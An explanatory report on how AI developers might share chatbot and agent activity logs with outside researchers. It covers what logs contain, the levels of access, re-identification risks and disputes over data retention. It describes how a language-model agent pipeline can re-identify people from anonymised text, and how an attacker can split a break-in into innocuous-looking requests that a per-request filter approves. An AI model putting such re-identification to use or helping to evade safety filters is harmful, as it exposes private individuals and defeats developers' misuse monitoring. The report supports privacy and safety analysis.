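# Sharing AI activity logs with trusted third parties: the barriers and the tools proposed to overcome them

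## What is in an activity log, and why do outsiders want to study it?

An activity log is the stored record of how people and software use an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on computers that a company controls, and the company usually keeps a copy of each request and reply for some time. The developer, meaning the company that trains a model and usually also runs it as a service, uses these records to look for misuse and improve its products. Academics, auditors, non-profit groups and public bodies would also like to study the logs, because the logs are the most direct evidence of what people do with AI once it is on the market, but few of them get access.

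Under one proposal, developers would share logs with trusted third parties, meaning outside analysts who get access the public does not have, on agreed terms. Researchers could then learn from private conversations without anyone publishing them.

### What a log contains

A log contains the content of an exchange, which is whatever the user typed or uploaded and whatever the model produced, and metadata such as the time, the account and the model version. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. The exported data included each message's text, conversation ID, message ID, creation time, model and content type. A company can hold much more than it exports. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit, mentions session identifiers, error logs, refusals, breaches of the usage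 policy, the user's device and location, and whether the user flagged an answer or asked for a new one.

An agent is software in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions that make another program do something, such as search a mailbox or run a command. An agent's log also has an entry for every tool call, with the details of the instruction and the result. The two records below are imaginary, but their fields are typical.

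| Field | Chat record | Agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Individual user, free plan | Design firm with 12 staff, paid plan |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | 3 March, 09:20 to 09:26 |
| Device and place | Phone, Manchester | Office computer, Leeds |
| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 |
| Input | Request for a short, firm email asking a client to pay an invoice that is six weeks late | Instruction to find every invoice more than 30 days late and remind the clients |
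| Tool calls | None | One search of the accounting system (five invoices found); five client files opened; five emails sent; one delivery error |
| Output | An email of 120 words with a gap for the bank details | A summary: four reminders delivered, one address out of date |
| User's later actions | Asked for a sterner version | Approved the sending of the emails |

The chat record contains only what one person chose to type, while the agent record adds the names, debts and addresses of five clients who had not used the AI system and did not know that anyone else had. The agent record also includes actions, because the agent sent the emails.

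Analysts distinguish between raw logs, in which they can read individual conversations or agent actions, and aggregate output, which counts or describes groups of conversations. For example, a raw log might contain an email about a late invoice, which aggregate output might include only under "drafting payment reminders, 0.4% of conversations".

Even a complete raw log omits most of the context of a conversation. The late invoice example comes from Nicholas. A user who asks a chatbot for an email about an unpaid bill may be preparing an awkward message to a business contact, or may be running a phishing scam, a fraud that tricks people into sending money or passwords. The words would be the same in both cases. Metadata sometimes helps. If an account requests the same email for 300 different "clients" in one night, a reviewer may suspect fraud, but that inference can be wrong. The agent record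 is a little more informative because there is a real accounting system behind it, although a fraudster can fill an accounting system with false invoices. Neither record shows what the clients did next.

An analyst trying to count frauds will therefore count requests that could be used for fraud. Nicholas describes the same difficulty in medicine. Suppose the news reports that somebody fell ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, and health officials want to know how often people use the chatbot to diagnose it. Some people who ask about the disease will have symptoms, some will be curious, and some will be testing the chatbot because they read the news.

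Some records are missing altogether because many business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (November 2026), Metz reported on a related arrangement in which companies store their prompts and responses on their own cloud services. A study of a developer's logs can therefore miss much of the use of AI inside large firms.

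### What logs can show that tests of a model cannot

Most outside scrutiny of AI is testing. Researchers score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, or they red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it do something harmful. Red-teaming can show that a chatbot will write a convincing scam email if the request is worded in the right way, but not how many people make that request. Nicholas calls this missing knowledge the "use case information gap". He observed that companies let outsiders probe their products for weaknesses but gave them no information on how people used those products.

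The gap between what companies and outsiders can see is wider for chatbots than it was for earlier technologies. Much of what people do on social media is public, so researchers can observe it without the company's help, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. The companies do have records. Nicholas read the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Copilot and Grok and found that all five services monitored what their users did. What companies disclosed in August 2024 was mostly customer success stories, which are not a fair sample.

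His case for opening the logs is a case about policy, and it begins with prevalence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Tests bear on the second part of that definition, but likelihood requires data on real use, and guesses are a poor substitute. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to set off a wave of cheating in schools, while early research from 2023 found high-school students cheating no more than before. (That finding is old by now and may not hold for today's students, which rather strengthens the point about needing current data.)

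Knowing how common a use is also matters when two aims conflict. In 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a group that tested leading chatbots on questions about US elections, found that they often gave inaccurate and sometimes harmful answers, such as the wrong polling place for a voter's postcode. Soon afterwards, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions anywhere in the world. This may have protected voters from falsehoods, or it may have cut them off from a mostly useful source. The answer depends on how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they wanted to know, and only Google had that data. Public agencies face a similar choice about how to use their staff's time. If the US agency responsible for the security of voting systems wrote guidance on chatbots, its staff would have less time to deal with cloned voices that target election officials or with foreign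 influence campaigns.

Logs may also record harms that nobody thought to test for, since tests cover only the problems their designers anticipate. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules, a craze that Nicholas links to TikTok, the videos were public, so journalists could warn people and health officials could respond. If a chatbot gave thousands of people an equally strange and dangerous piece of advice, each would receive it in private, and only someone with access to the logs could see the pattern.

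Nicholas himself raises a serious objection to this argument. Scholars of transparency have found that disclosure often changes very little, because the recipients have no power to act on the information or because the disclosure wasn't designed for a particular reader. It can even do harm by shifting oversight onto watchdog groups with few staff. He replies that AI usage data would go to funded researchers while lawmakers are writing AI rules, and that it would serve the definite purpose of providing better evidence for those rules. This reply is reasonable, but in 2024 it was a prediction that could not be checked, because no developer had publicly shared logs with outside researchers.

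Logs cover only what users have already tried with the models available to them. A very rare and very destructive misuse may not appear in a sample of conversations, and it should be caught before it happens. Red-teaming is better suited to that kind of danger, while logs are most useful for the common, gradual or unexpected harms that red teams tend to miss.

### The levels of access

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to users' logs among the field's unsolved technical problems. Its definition of access requires that outsiders obtain the data they need "while avoiding unacceptable privacy costs". Developers could meet that condition in several ways, which differ in how much of the record outsiders receive.

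The most limited form of access is published statistics. The developer chooses the questions, analyses its own logs and releases the totals. Anthropic (2026) does this in its Economic Index, and reported in June 2026 that work-related requests to Claude drop at weekends. Another example is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The researchers worked under Microsoft's own privacy review, analysed files containing only labels and measurements instead of text, and reported nothing about groups of 200 users or fewer. Companies vary in how much they publish, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on their openness, includes indicators for usage by country and for the split between consumers and businesses. These statistics carry little risk for users, but outsiders have no way to ask questions of their own.

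A developer can go further and answer outsiders' questions. The outsider decides what to ask, the developer's staff run the analysis, and the outsider receives aggregate output. Anthropic's spring 2026 pilot worked this way, with three research groups designing studies of Claude conversations without seeing the conversations themselves.

With remote execution, outsiders choose the question and also write the analysis. Their code runs where the data is kept, and only approved results leave, so they cannot take away a copy of the conversations. A data clean room is a controlled environment built for this purpose. Remote execution gives researchers flexibility. An economist could fit a statistical model that the developer's own tools do not offer, or change the method after seeing the first results, without needing the developer's staff to do the work each time.

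Sharing raw logs under an agreement is a larger step, because the outsider can read individual conversations and is bound mainly by a promise. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes a plan to offer part of its data on such terms. Researchers at academic institutions may apply for a defined subset, for a stated purpose, if they sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone, pass the data on or use it commercially. A researcher who reads the text can check whether a conversation that software labelled "medical advice" was about medicine, which is hard to do from totals.

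Public release is the most open level, since anyone can download the data without asking permission. The best-known example is WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share what they wrote in exchange for free use of the model.

The conversations in these last two datasets came from users rather than from a developer's own store. This affects the quality of the evidence as well as consent. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that public datasets lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. For a question about office work, a well-made statistic from a developer's full logs could be more useful than a million public chats, even though the chats are easier to access.

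### What makes a third party "trusted"

Unless logs are released publicly, someone has to decide who gets access, usually starting by vetting applicants. A university post and a stated research purpose are easy to check, which is presumably why *How People Use ChatGPT* relies on them, but requiring them shuts out journalists and campaign groups. A developer can also pick people it knows. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company chose its first partners partly because it already had a relationship with them. That is sensible for a trial but a weak basis for a permanent scheme, since researchers who have criticised a company are less likely to be on good terms with it.

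A contract then sets out what the outsider may do with the material. Its terms matter most when the outsider receives raw logs, because the developer can punish a leak from a university's server but cannot undo it. Restricted storage and a short list of people with access are likewise essential for anyone who holds raw logs, but nearly irrelevant for a researcher who only receives totals. In general, the parties can rely less on trust when the technical arrangement itself prevents more kinds of misuse.

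Vetting, contracts and security protect users and the company from outside researchers, but the researchers' findings also need protection from the company. Nicholas argues that developers may screen applicants and insist on safeguards, but should not have the final say on publication or forbid researchers to discuss their results. He suggests that neutral bodies approve people and projects. The same dispute has arisen over safety evaluators, the outside specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Under the arrangement it describes, six staff of the non-profit METR received company hardware, office space and the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow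 redactions, but had no access to customer data.

### PAI's survey of 12 providers

In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 progress report from the Partnership on AI (PAI), Pratt and Tanjaya examined what the providers of foundation models record and disclose after release. PAI is a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, and foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Pratt and Tanjaya divided the sharing of usage information into five processes. One is creating tools for sharing activity logs with trusted third parties, which they separate from publishing aggregate statistics. The distinction is useful because a company can publish many statistics without letting outsiders examine the data behind them.

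Pratt and Tanjaya selected 12 organisations. The Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI provided open models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI kept their models on their own or their partners' servers. For each process, the PAI team searched public documents for evidence that a provider had adopted it or was helping to do so, then asked the provider for corrections and additions. The rating depended on the number of adopters: "none" for zero, "low" for one to three or for partial efforts, "medium" for four to six and "high" for seven or more. As of November 2024, the tools for sharing logs were rated "none". Aggregate usage statistics were rated "low", and Anthropic's published analyses were the main example to build on.

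PAI's finding of zero is less certain for Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI, which did not respond. PAI had only their public documents to go on, and those would not have shown a confidential arrangement with a university. OpenAI's missing response matters most because it runs ChatGPT. The seven open providers receive no logs, and so have none to share, when other people run the models on their own machines, although several of these companies also run their own chatbots. PAI also recorded only whether each process existed and did not judge its quality. Still, the result agrees with what Nicholas, one of the experts PAI consulted, had reported three months earlier, and a public programme of any size would have been hard to miss.

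Pratt and Tanjaya cautioned that a low rating can mean that a process is not feasible or that companies do not want to adopt it. They suspected some of both, and pointed to, among other things, how logs and permissions are scattered across organisations. They cited two examples of what such tools might look like, WildChat and PySyft, which is software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets analysts work on data they can neither see nor copy. The Allen Institute for AI, one of the 12 providers, publishes WildChat, but the conversations in it are with ChatGPT, not the institute's own models, and PAI still rated the process "none". Pratt and Tanjaya made the fairly modest recommendation that companies release what they have, including activity logs, in aggregated form to both the public and trusted third parties.

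Trials have taken place since, including a 2026 pilot by Anthropic. The company believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The researchers received grouped answers and no raw logs, so judged strictly the pilot might be only a partial effort, but one partial effort is enough to raise a rating on PAI's scale from "none" to "low".

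## Why does removing names not make logs safe to share?

Deleting names from a log can leave enough detail for re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to a real person. Names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers are direct identifiers, details that point to one person without any further information. Deleting them before an outsider sees the log is the simplest way to protect the people in it. This is easy in a table of customer records, where a developer can drop the columns that hold them. A conversation has no columns, and users mention their jobs, homes, illnesses and relatives wherever the subject comes up, so identifying details can appear anywhere in the text.

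### How harmless details add up

Suppose a veterinary nurse lives in a city of a million adults. Over a few weeks, she asks a chatbot to reword an email about the nurses' weekend rota, and asks it whether roadworks in her suburb will affect parking and why her knee still hurts after the city marathon. She also asks about the side effects of an antidepressant, which she has not mentioned at work. The developer deletes her name and shares all her conversations under one random number.

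| What the log reveals | Share of the city's adults | Adults who fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All | 1,000,000 |
| She is a veterinary nurse | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| She lives in a suburb of 40,000 adults | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| She ran the marathon | 1 in 200 | 0.1 |

The nurse fits the description, and the expected number of other people who fit it is about 0.1, so there is roughly a 90% chance that she is the only match. The multiplication assumes the details are unrelated. If veterinary nurses were three times as likely as other adults to run marathons, the expected number of others would rise to 0.3 and the chance that she is the only match would fall to about 74%.

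The marathon publishes its finishers, and the city's veterinary practices list their nurses on their websites. Anyone who spends an evening comparing the lists will probably find her name and learn about the antidepressant.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the same thing happens in real populations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Free text adds clues that a form would not collect, such as a writer's habit of never using capital letters.

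The random number made the nurse much easier to identify because it linked the nurse's conversations. Without it, an outsider would see one conversation that fits 500 people, another that fits 40,000 and a third that fits 5,000. Separating a person's conversations therefore protects privacy, although one long conversation can contain all three details. It also prevents researchers from studying how a person's reliance on a chatbot grows over months, because they can't tell which conversations belong to the same person.

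### The AOL search logs

AOL, an American internet company, made this mistake in August 2006 when it published about 20 million search queries for academics to study. The queries came from roughly 650,000 users over three months. AOL had replaced each username with a number, but it left the text of the queries unchanged and used the same number for all of a user's queries.

Within days, *New York Times* reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller had identified user 4417749. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, a small town in Georgia, for homes sold in a particular housing development, and for several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the user's searches were hers. They included queries about her health and about single men her age. AOL withdrew the file, but other people had already copied it.

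A search query is usually a few words long, but chatbot users write whole paragraphs and paste in documents. An equivalent release of chat logs would therefore give reporters much more information to identify users with.

### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with at most one from each internet address. A commercial detector found some kind of personal information in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already run a removal tool over the data. That tool used fixed rules and often missed details in an unusual format.

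The 70% figure overstates the number of real disclosures. Many WildChat users were writing stories, and the detector could not distinguish invented names from real ones. It also mislabelled pieces of code as web addresses. But some of the personal information it found was real, including a passport number, and turned up in tasks that sound impersonal. The detector flagged personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, presumably because people paste in letters and files without removing personal details first.

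Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive subject that these detectors are not built to catch, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk contained no identifier. These rates may not hold for ordinary ChatGPT users. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, and the conversations are with models that are several generations old.

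### Re-identification by language models

Until recently, most people in a leaked log were protected in practice because identifying them took hours of skilled work, and few were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents have removed that protection. They gave an agent a description of a person based on that person's own writing and told it to search the web for the person's name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

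Lermen and colleagues' most relevant test used partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews its AI system conducted with 125 scientists about their use of AI. An earlier researcher, Li, had tried to identify the scientists in 24 of these transcripts and recovered six identities. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 of them and refused or gave up on the other 22. The team judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the nine, and scientists are easy to identify because they publish papers about the same projects they discuss. Still, the attack probably identified 7% of the 125 scientists from transcripts that Anthropic had prepared for release.

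In a larger test, the team could check the agent's answers because all 338 people in it, users of the technology forum Hacker News, had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The team removed names, usernames and links from the descriptions of these users. The agent still correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. The success rate would be lower for people who try to hide their identity, which these users did not.

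To attack many people at once, the team built a four-step process. A language model extracts identifying details from each person's text, a search compares them with a large pool of candidates, a model reasons about the best matches, and the process names someone only if the confidence score is high enough. With the threshold set so that 99% of the names given were correct, the process linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method that used no language model. On a harder task, matching the same person's comments across different film forums on Reddit, it found only 2.8% of the matches. The risk therefore depends heavily on what people write about. Career details reveal much more about who someone is than opinions on films do, and people who use a chatbot for work will tell it a lot about their careers.

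Models have lowered the price of identifying someone, though Lermen and colleagues do not claim that the models notice anything a good investigator would miss. Nobody would have hired a detective to find the veterinary nurse, but a curious or malicious person might spend $4 to do it.

### Tests for anonymity

Regulators need a way to decide when data is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board put out for consultation in July, set three tests:

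- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of details that relates to a single individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person, in the short definition of McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a law firm's briefing.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is about one identifiable person, could affect that person, and could not have come from general knowledge.

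The nurse's log fails all three tests. Her combination of job, suburb and marathon is almost certainly unique in the data. The list of marathon finishers and the practice websites link the log to her name. The conclusion that she takes an antidepressant is about her, could affect her at work, and comes from her own conversations. But if a reader learned from the log that many runners have sore knees and guessed that she does too, that would not breach the inference test, because the guess is based on runners in general.

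Data that fails a test may still count as anonymous if the chance of anyone identifying a person is insignificant in practice. This can depend on who holds the data. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without names to an independent research institute. The records are personal data for the hospital, but they may be anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic means of identifying the patients. An AI developer could hope to share logs with a university on the same basis.

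Removing names is unlikely to make chat logs anonymous to a university, because its researchers can search the web for information that identifies someone, such as a list of marathon finishers. The draft does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one, and gives it weight only as a supplement to technical measures. The university also cannot dismiss the risk by saying that its researchers have no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and people identify others by accident. The draft adds that AI agents will probably make re-identification faster and cheaper. If even one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles that person's records separately.

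The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify people from the data. This imaginary person starts with no prior knowledge but is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The intruder has no specialist skills such as hacking and does not commit burglary. The test is practical because an organisation can pay someone to try to identify people this way.

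The nurse's logs would fail this test, which assumes an intruder without special skills. That assumption was more reassuring when re-identifying people at scale needed expertise, but such an intruder can now use an AI agent that has the skills. An acquaintance can also be a greater danger than a stranger. A colleague who already knows that the nurse ran the marathon and lives in the suburb might recognise her from a single conversation.

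### Automated redaction and Project Lily

Developers could remove more than names. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small language model that marks personal details in text so that other software can mask them. It covers eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Because it uses the surrounding words as context, it can catch details that a fixed rule would miss.

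OpenAI reported that the filter found 98% of the personal details in a standard benchmark of artificial text. At that rate, a log with a million such details would keep about 20,000 of them. The filter could miss more in real logs. On a benchmark from a specialised field, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 54% before OpenAI trained it on examples from that field and 96% afterwards. OpenAI (2026) warns in the filter's model card that it can miss uncommon names, initials, regional naming customs and new kinds of password. It can also mask harmless text, which removes material researchers need.

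The larger limitation is that the filter is designed to mask identifiers and often keep context that is not strongly tied to a person, so the nurse's job and marathon would probably stay in the log. If it masked her suburb as a location, the expected number of other adults who fit her description would rise from 0.1 to 2.5, which still leaves a shortlist of three or four people, including her. OpenAI says that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

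In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. He drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told him that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

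According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarised the investigation, each conversation came with a summary of the user's past dealings with ChatGPT, sometimes including their location. Such a summary undoes the protection of separating a person's conversations. It could put the nurse's job, suburb and marathon together, even if she mentioned them months apart.

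It is harder to establish what OpenAI had told users. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* said that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A reader could easily take that to mean that only machines would see the conversations. When Cox asked whether OpenAI had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly, International Business Times Australia reported. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a page that mentioned human review to "improve model performance". Its help pages now list that purpose among the reasons staff and service providers may see content, and advise users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. The setting that allows content to be used to improve models is on by default for personal accounts.

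Other developers have similar programmes. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what its contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may have access to some personal information. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the 404 Media report.

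These programmes weaken the blanket claim that conversations are too private for outsiders to read. A company that lets hundreds of contractors read filtered chats would struggle to explain why a few vetted academics could not read them under equal security. It could fairly reply that contractors follow its instructions, while independent researchers choose their own questions. But using contractors only gives the company more control. It doesn't make users' chats more private, because strangers read them either way.

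### When nobody is identified

Even if redaction worked perfectly and nobody could identify the nurse, she might still object to a stranger reading her question about antidepressants. The best-known form of this objection is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity". People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and Nissenbaum argues that breaking those norms violates privacy. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her case with a specialist, but she would be appalled if the doctor told it as an anecdote at dinner, even without her name.

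The norms for chatbots are unsettled, but some evidence suggests that users expect their chats to stay private. In several of the Project Lily conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

Consent is the most direct reply. If users know who will read their conversations and agree to it, the reading no longer goes against their expectations. But a setting that is on by default is poor evidence that they agreed. Even clear consent has limits. WildChat's users accepted terms that covered sharing, and some still typed things they almost certainly didn't want the public to see. A user also can't consent on behalf of a colleague whose email she pastes into the chat. And a study limited to people who consent may be unrepresentative, because those who refuse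 may use chatbots differently.

A developer could also strictly limit what the logs are used for. It could allow a named team to study how chatbots answer questions about medicines, forbid every other use, and require the team to delete the data afterwards. Medical researchers in many countries use patient records on similar terms, with approval from an ethics committee in place of individual consent. This keeps the sample complete, and many users might mind it less than having their chats used to tune a product. But users cannot check that anyone respects the limits, and the limits cannot have shaped users' expectations if users never heard of them. EU law partly addresses this second problem. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the company that collects the data must tell people who will receive it.

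The objection is strongest when a developer shares raw logs for a person to read. It is much weaker when software reads the logs and outsiders receive only totals, particularly if the developer withholds totals for small groups or adds random noise. Totals can still reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined pay of its six engineers, and an internal report gives the combined pay of five of them. Anyone with both figures can subtract one from the other to get the sixth engineer's salary.

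## Who holds the logs, and whose permission is needed to share them?

A developer can share only the logs that it holds and has the right to pass on. Several companies may handle a single request, and each may keep a different part of the record under a different contract.

### One request, three arrangements

Suppose the owner of a small design firm uses an AI developer's own chatbot to write an email asking a client to pay an overdue invoice. The developer would log the exchange and she would have a copy in her chat history, but only she would know whether the invoice was real. The developer could share its log without another company's permission, within the limits of its privacy policy and the law, and she could give her copy to anyone.

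She could instead press a "remind client" button in her accounting software. The software company is a deployer, a business that builds a product on a developer's model. Its program adds the client's payment history and instructions about tone, then sends everything to the developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The developer receives the text under the software company's account and may not know who pressed the button. The software company knows how long the invoice has been in the accounts, whether the owner changed the email before sending it, and often whether the client paid. These facts would help an analyst tell a payment reminder from a phishing scam.

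Permission is harder to get in this case because the developer's contract with the software company limits what the developer may do with the text, and the software company has made its own promises to the design firm. A researcher who wanted the full record might need all three to agree. A fourth company may also be involved, because many deployers reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock. In *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, a forum user, TomAnthony, quoted Amazon's warning to customers that their data leaves its "data and security boundary" once they opt into data retention. This implies that without retention the text stays with Amazon, and the developer has no log to share.

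Finally, the owner could use an open model. If a hosting company runs it for her, that company sees the request, but the model's developer does not. If she runs it on her own laptop, there may be no log unless her software saves one.

| Arrangement | Who can see the log | Who knows the context | Who must agree to its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot | Developer and user | User | Developer, or the user for her own copy |
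| Deployer's product | Deployer, and the developer if its contract lets it keep a copy | User and deployer | Deployer and often its customer, plus the developer for its copy |
| Open model at a hosting company | Host, and any company that passed the request on | User, and the deployer if there is one | Host and its customer |
| Open model on the user's machine | User | User | User |

### Why the companies do not combine their records

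Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that deployers may be best placed to collect information about use, while developers are better placed to combine and publish it. This division makes sense because the deployer knows the context and the developer serves many products. But nobody has agreed to it, and participants in PAI's project repeatedly described "finger-pointing", in which each organisation shifts the responsibility to another. For example, an accounting company can say that the model is the developer's, and the developer can reply that it is the accounting company that has the customers.

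Contracts that permit sharing are often missing as well. A hosting company may be well placed to gather feedback on a model but have no agreement that lets it send that feedback to the developer. Even inside one company, privacy and antitrust concerns can prevent one team from sharing data with another.

Pratt and Tanjaya give the example of an incident report, such as one about discrimination, that has to pass from the user to the deployer and then to the developer. Suppose the design firm's owner notices that her reminders are harsher when the client has a foreign surname. She must document and report this, though she can compare only her own few emails. The accounting company can compare thousands, but it has to work out whether the model or its own instructions caused the difference. Only the developer can check whether other products built on the model have the same bias, and it may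 have promised not to keep text from those products. If anyone in this chain fails to act, the harsh emails continue. Pratt and Tanjaya therefore advise the companies to agree in advance how to pass on such reports and to check that their procedures are compatible.

A researcher who obtained logs from several companies would still struggle to combine them. One company might store a whole conversation as a single record while another stores every tool call separately, so a count of "records" across the two would be meaningless. Pratt and Tanjaya also found no agreed definition of a serious incident and no agreed format for companies' summaries of user feedback.

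Pratt and Tanjaya also found no agreed organisation, process or database for collecting data on how foundation models are used. Other fields have them. US road-safety officials sample police reports of crashes and use them to judge the costs and benefits of safety rules. In the UK, the members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, pool their records of fraud.

These problems are worse for open models, because their developers receive no logs from the people who run them. Hosting companies have some of the records, but a developer may not know which hosts offer its model.

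### Business secrets and zero data retention

A deployer has its own reasons to keep logs private, because they can reveal how its product works. Each request from the accounting software contains the hidden instructions the company wrote for the model, perhaps after months of testing. A competitor who read a few hundred requests could copy the instructions, see which customer data the software relies on, and learn where it fails.

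Aggregate output is safer but can still reveal a business secret. If a published table shows that "payment reminders for dental practices" doubled in a month, and only one company sells such a product, its rivals learn its growth rate. A rule that withholds any group with fewer than 200 users would not prevent this, because the product may have thousands of users. The rule would have to count businesses as well as users.

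The developer may also compete with its customers. Claudionor Coelho of Ridge Security, quoted in the trade publication Global Security Mag, noted that Anthropic was expanding into industries such as finance and biotechnology. He asked whether AI companies use customers' data, or metadata about their use, to decide which markets to enter. He offered no evidence that they do, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train models on business customers' data by default. But a promise not to train on data does not rule out studying it for business strategy.

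Developers therefore promise their business customers confidentiality, and Pratt and Tanjaya note that these promises may prevent a developer from sharing even a description of what a customer uses the model for. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers excluded business customers. Zero data retention leaves the developer with no text to share.

Zero retention biases the logs because the customers most likely to insist on it are those with the most sensitive material, such as law firms, hospitals and defence contractors. If legal work made up 10% of a model's use, and zero retention covered 80% of legal work but only 10% of everything else, the log would contain 2 legal requests and 81 others out of every 100 made. A researcher using the log would conclude that legal work was 2.4% of use, about a quarter of the true figure. She could correct the error if she knew how much each industry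 withheld, but a provider that keeps no text may not know that either.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and replies be kept for at least 30 days for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the latter of which only approved partners can use. The rule also applied on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected only organisations with zero-retention arrangements.

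The company's reason was security. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the policy, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker can divide a break-in into small jobs that each look like routine maintenance, such as listing the computers on a network or repairing a script. A filter that examines each request separately, without keeping earlier ones, may approve them all.

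Several large companies objected or restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Global Security Mag reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before Palantir would offer the latest model through its software. The chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work that involved proprietary software.

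The specialists in the same article disagreed about whether these companies were overreacting. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared the protests to early fears about cloud computing, which faded as companies got used to it. He pointed out that organisations already keep logs of their databases and email for security and audits. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs argued that developers cannot build adequate safeguards against new kinds of abuse without keeping logs for a time.

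Strand's comparison is weaker than it looks, because an organisation keeps its email and database logs for its own purposes, while Anthropic keeps these logs for Anthropic's purposes. He also said his firm runs open models on its own machines for particularly sensitive work, which is roughly what Nvidia did.

Donald McFarlane of Xcape argued that a company that gives its code to an AI provider still owns it, much as a person who leaves a coat in a cloakroom still owns the coat, and that the provider should use the code only for the agreed purpose. He added that thousands of dull interactions can together reveal something very sensitive. A commenter on lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, made a similar point about coding agents, whose traffic can amount to a company's entire codebase. The commenter also objected that Anthropic promised deletion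 after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The exceptions are safety investigations and legal requirements to keep the data.

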